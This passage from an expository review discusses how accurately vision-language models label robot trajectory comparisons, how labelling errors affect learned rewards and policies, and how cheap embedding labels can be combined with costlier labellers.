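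Some labeling errors come from the order of the images rather than their content. Müller and Kudenko showed Ovis2 every pair in both orders, and it chose the second image at least 80% of the time on all four tasks. On the window task, it chose the first image in only 639 of 10,000 comparisons. A model that consistently prefers one image of a pair chooses the first image in exactly one of the two orders, so Ovis2 was consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs. On at least 87% of pairs, its choice depended on the order. If the order is random, such labels cancel out on average, so they waste queries but don't bias the learned reward toward a wrong goal.

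Much stronger models still misjudge small steps. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested that year's models on 1,117 videos of real robots. In one test, a model was given two images taken a second apart and had to decide whether the robot had moved closer to completing its task or further away. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best balance between the two answers, was right 86.5% of the time. But the robot had moved closer in 90% of the pairs, so always answering "closer" would have scored higher. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised only 36% of the steps that lost progress, Claude Opus 5.5 33% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 38%.

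The models detected dropped objects more often than other setbacks. They detected only 4% to 35% of the cases where a robot neatly put an object in the wrong place, which was hardly more often than they reported a setback in general. A wrong placement looks like progress unless you check the destination against the instruction. When the camera didn't show the decisive part of the scene, most models still reported progress, although the instructions gave them no option to decline.

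Models judged the outcomes of whole attempts much better than single steps. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored the final states of several attempts at the same task, the highest-scoring attempt was the most complete one in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. So labels on whole attempts may be more trustworthy than labels on single steps, but the reward model then has to learn which steps mattered.

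### What wrong labels do to the agent

Luu and colleagues skipped the reward model and trained policies directly on Gemini's labels, with contrastive preference learning. They used 2,500 recorded episodes per task, about half of them successful, and showed Gemini the first, middle and last image of each segment. Averaged over the four tasks, the results were:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings | 52% |
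| Gemini's labels, with a reward model | 62% |
| Gemini's labels, policy trained directly | 70% |
| True labels, policy trained directly | 78% |

Although 20–30% of the labels were wrong, direct training achieved about two thirds of the improvement achieved with true labels. Luu and colleagues tuned one training setting separately for each task, which probably inflates the 70% figure slightly. Discarding the pairs that Gemini labeled equal raised success by one to five percentage points. Direct training also did best on a real robot arm at lifting a banana and opening a drawer, in ten trials per method.

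The share of wrong labels doesn't predict the damage well, because it also matters which pairs are mislabelled. The smallest model that Li and colleagues tested mislabelled 46% of the pole-balancing pairs, yet the agent trained on its labels scored −201, where 0 is perfect. An agent trained on labels with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, so its labels on clearly different ones were still useful. With the two larger models, random errors did less harm than the models' own errors, but those results come from single runs. On the football task, no agent learned to score goals reliably with any of the labels.

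Li and colleagues also used a script to make particular kinds of labelling mistakes on tasks with simulated walking and running robots. When 40% of the labels for the running cheetah were wrong, agents scored 309 if the errors were random, 270 if they fell on similar trajectories, and 2 if they fell on pairs to which the reward model gave nearly equal rewards. Yu found that mistakes on near-ties do little harm, but Yu's pairs really did have similar outcomes. A reward model can also give two trajectories nearly equal rewards because it hasn't yet learned the difference between them. Many selection rules choose exactly these pairs for labelling, so a labelling model that gets them wrong could do more damage than its average accuracy suggests.

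The algorithm in these tests was designed to detect random errors and often missed clustered ones. *SURF*, which generates extra labels from its own reward model, often did worst of the four algorithms compared, probably because it multiplied the mistakes.

### Cheap labels for most pairs

A smaller kind of model can label a pair in under 0.009 seconds. A vision-language embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers $u$ and an image $o$ into a list $v(o)$, and its training brings matching texts and images close together. The reward for an image is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

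$$r(o) = \frac{u \cdot v(o)}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v(o) \rVert}.$$

Summing this reward over each clip and choosing the clip with the higher total gives a preference label. On robot-arm tasks, such rewards are too noisy to work alone. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use them to label most pairs and send only the doubtful ones to a more expensive labeller, which could be a person or a large vision-language model.

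To find the doubtful pairs, the algorithm computes the surprise of each cheap label, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gives that label. It keeps labels with low surprise and reverses those with a surprise above 6.9, which corresponds to a probability below about one in a thousand. Pairs in between are candidates for the expensive labeller, whose answers also train two small networks added to the embedding model.

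On most of eight robot-arm tasks, this method matched *PEBBLE* with half as many expensive labels. It saved 64% of them for pressing a button, 67% for sweeping and 80% for opening a drawer. When the embedding model had already adapted to a related task, the method needed as few as 2,500 expensive labels to match *PEBBLE* with 25,000. With Gemini as the expensive labeller, it matched *RL-VLM-F* with 10,000 calls instead of 20,000. These budgets are still too large for a robot dog's owner.

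### When the true goal is already known

Wrong labels can't change the goal if they only help the agent to find it. Müller and Kudenko assume that a simple, correct reward exists, such as 1 for every step in which the door is open. The trouble with such a reward is that an agent exploring at random may never open the door, and then it has nothing to learn from. They turn the reward model into a potential,

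$$\Phi(s) = \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{-r_\theta(s)}},$$

and use it for potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the potential is zero where an episode ends. Bad labels can only slow the agent down.

To test how label accuracy affects learning, Müller and Kudenko replaced the labelling model with a script of fixed accuracy and trained 20 agents to open a door at each accuracy level. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the labels were right. Agents given only wrong labels started slowly but still learned to open the door, and eventually did better than agents given no labels. Rewarding the wrong behaviour may have helped by making the agents explore.

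With real labels from the small models, the method did better than the simple reward alone in every task, though only slightly where the labels were no better than guesses. Adding the fitted reward directly, without turning it into a potential, led to poor policies on three tasks.

This protection works only if someone has already written the true reward. That is easy when the goal is an open door, but no one can write a rule that gives a reward of 1 for every natural step of a walk. When people can recognize a goal but can't specify it, the labels have to define it, and any labeling errors become part of that definition.

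### Comparisons beside progress scores

Comparisons are now one of several ways to judge robot behaviour. Liang and colleagues surveyed 114 methods that judge it with large pretrained models, and sorted them by the question each method is used to answer.

| Question | Methods |
|---|---|
| Did the robot succeed, or will it fail? | 12 |
| How far along is the task? | 29 |
| Which is better? | 23 |
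| Which stage has it reached, how long will it still take, or what reward is still to come? | 26 |
| Several of these at once | 24 |

About a fifth of the methods mainly compare trajectories, and some in the last group also do so. *Robometer*, for example, returns a progress score, a success label and a preference between two trajectories. *Flora-Rewarder*, also in the last group, can grade an attempt from 1 to 5 or score it against a rubric for the task. The survey classifies methods by output and not by training data, so the 23 include models that learned from the order of frames in a video, without any preference labels.

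Progress scores are popular partly because time stamps can serve as training labels, since a later frame in a recording of a successful attempt usually shows more progress. But models trained this way can learn to track elapsed time instead of progress. One common test checks whether scores rise over time in successful videos, and a program that reads only the elapsed time gets a perfect result. Progress scores are also poorly suited to judging gaits, because one walk can be better than another without being closer to completion.

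### The owner's unstated taste

A labelling model has only the prompt, the images and what it learned in training. Müller and Kudenko give an example in which this isn't enough. In one image, the robot has let go of the handle but the object is closer to its goal. In the other, the robot has a firm grip but has made less progress. Either image can be the better one, depending on whether control or progress matters more, and the instruction to open a door doesn't settle that. Müller and Kudenko put progress first when they measured accuracy, so a reasonable answer from a model that put control first would have counted as wrong.

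Vision-language models could still judge part of a tacit objective. They are trained on a vast number of pictures and descriptions, and may recognise a natural walk even though nobody can define one. If so, there would be less reason to ask people about qualities on which most of them agree. But the experiments with labelling models used goals that anyone can state in a sentence, such as an open drawer or an upright pole. Three still images from a clip would also show little of a gait's rhythm and nothing of its sound.

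An AI model can't label according to an individual's taste unless the prompt describes it. Suppose two owners both write "walk naturally", but one of them likes a slightly bouncy gait. The labelling model receives the same prompt and clips for both, so it returns the same labels, apart from random variation, and both robots learn the same walk. More labels from the model wouldn't change this. The owner has to provide the missing information, either in a better prompt or, if they can't describe the difference, by comparing clips themselves.

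Combining a few answers from the owner with many from a model is therefore an obvious next step, but there is little evidence on how well it works. For chatbots, *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a small set of human judgements to help select millions of pairs. Liang and colleagues list two robot reward models, *TrustRoboReward* and *VeriFine-Judge*, for which people corrected an AI model's judgements. Ghosh and colleagues come closest to this combination for preference labels, but they report no tests with human labellers.

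The rule for choosing queries might also miss differences in taste. It sends a pair to the expensive labeller when the reward model fits the cheap label poorly. If both rank a smooth walk higher, the algorithm accepts the cheap label and never asks the owner, even if the owner prefers a bouncy walk.
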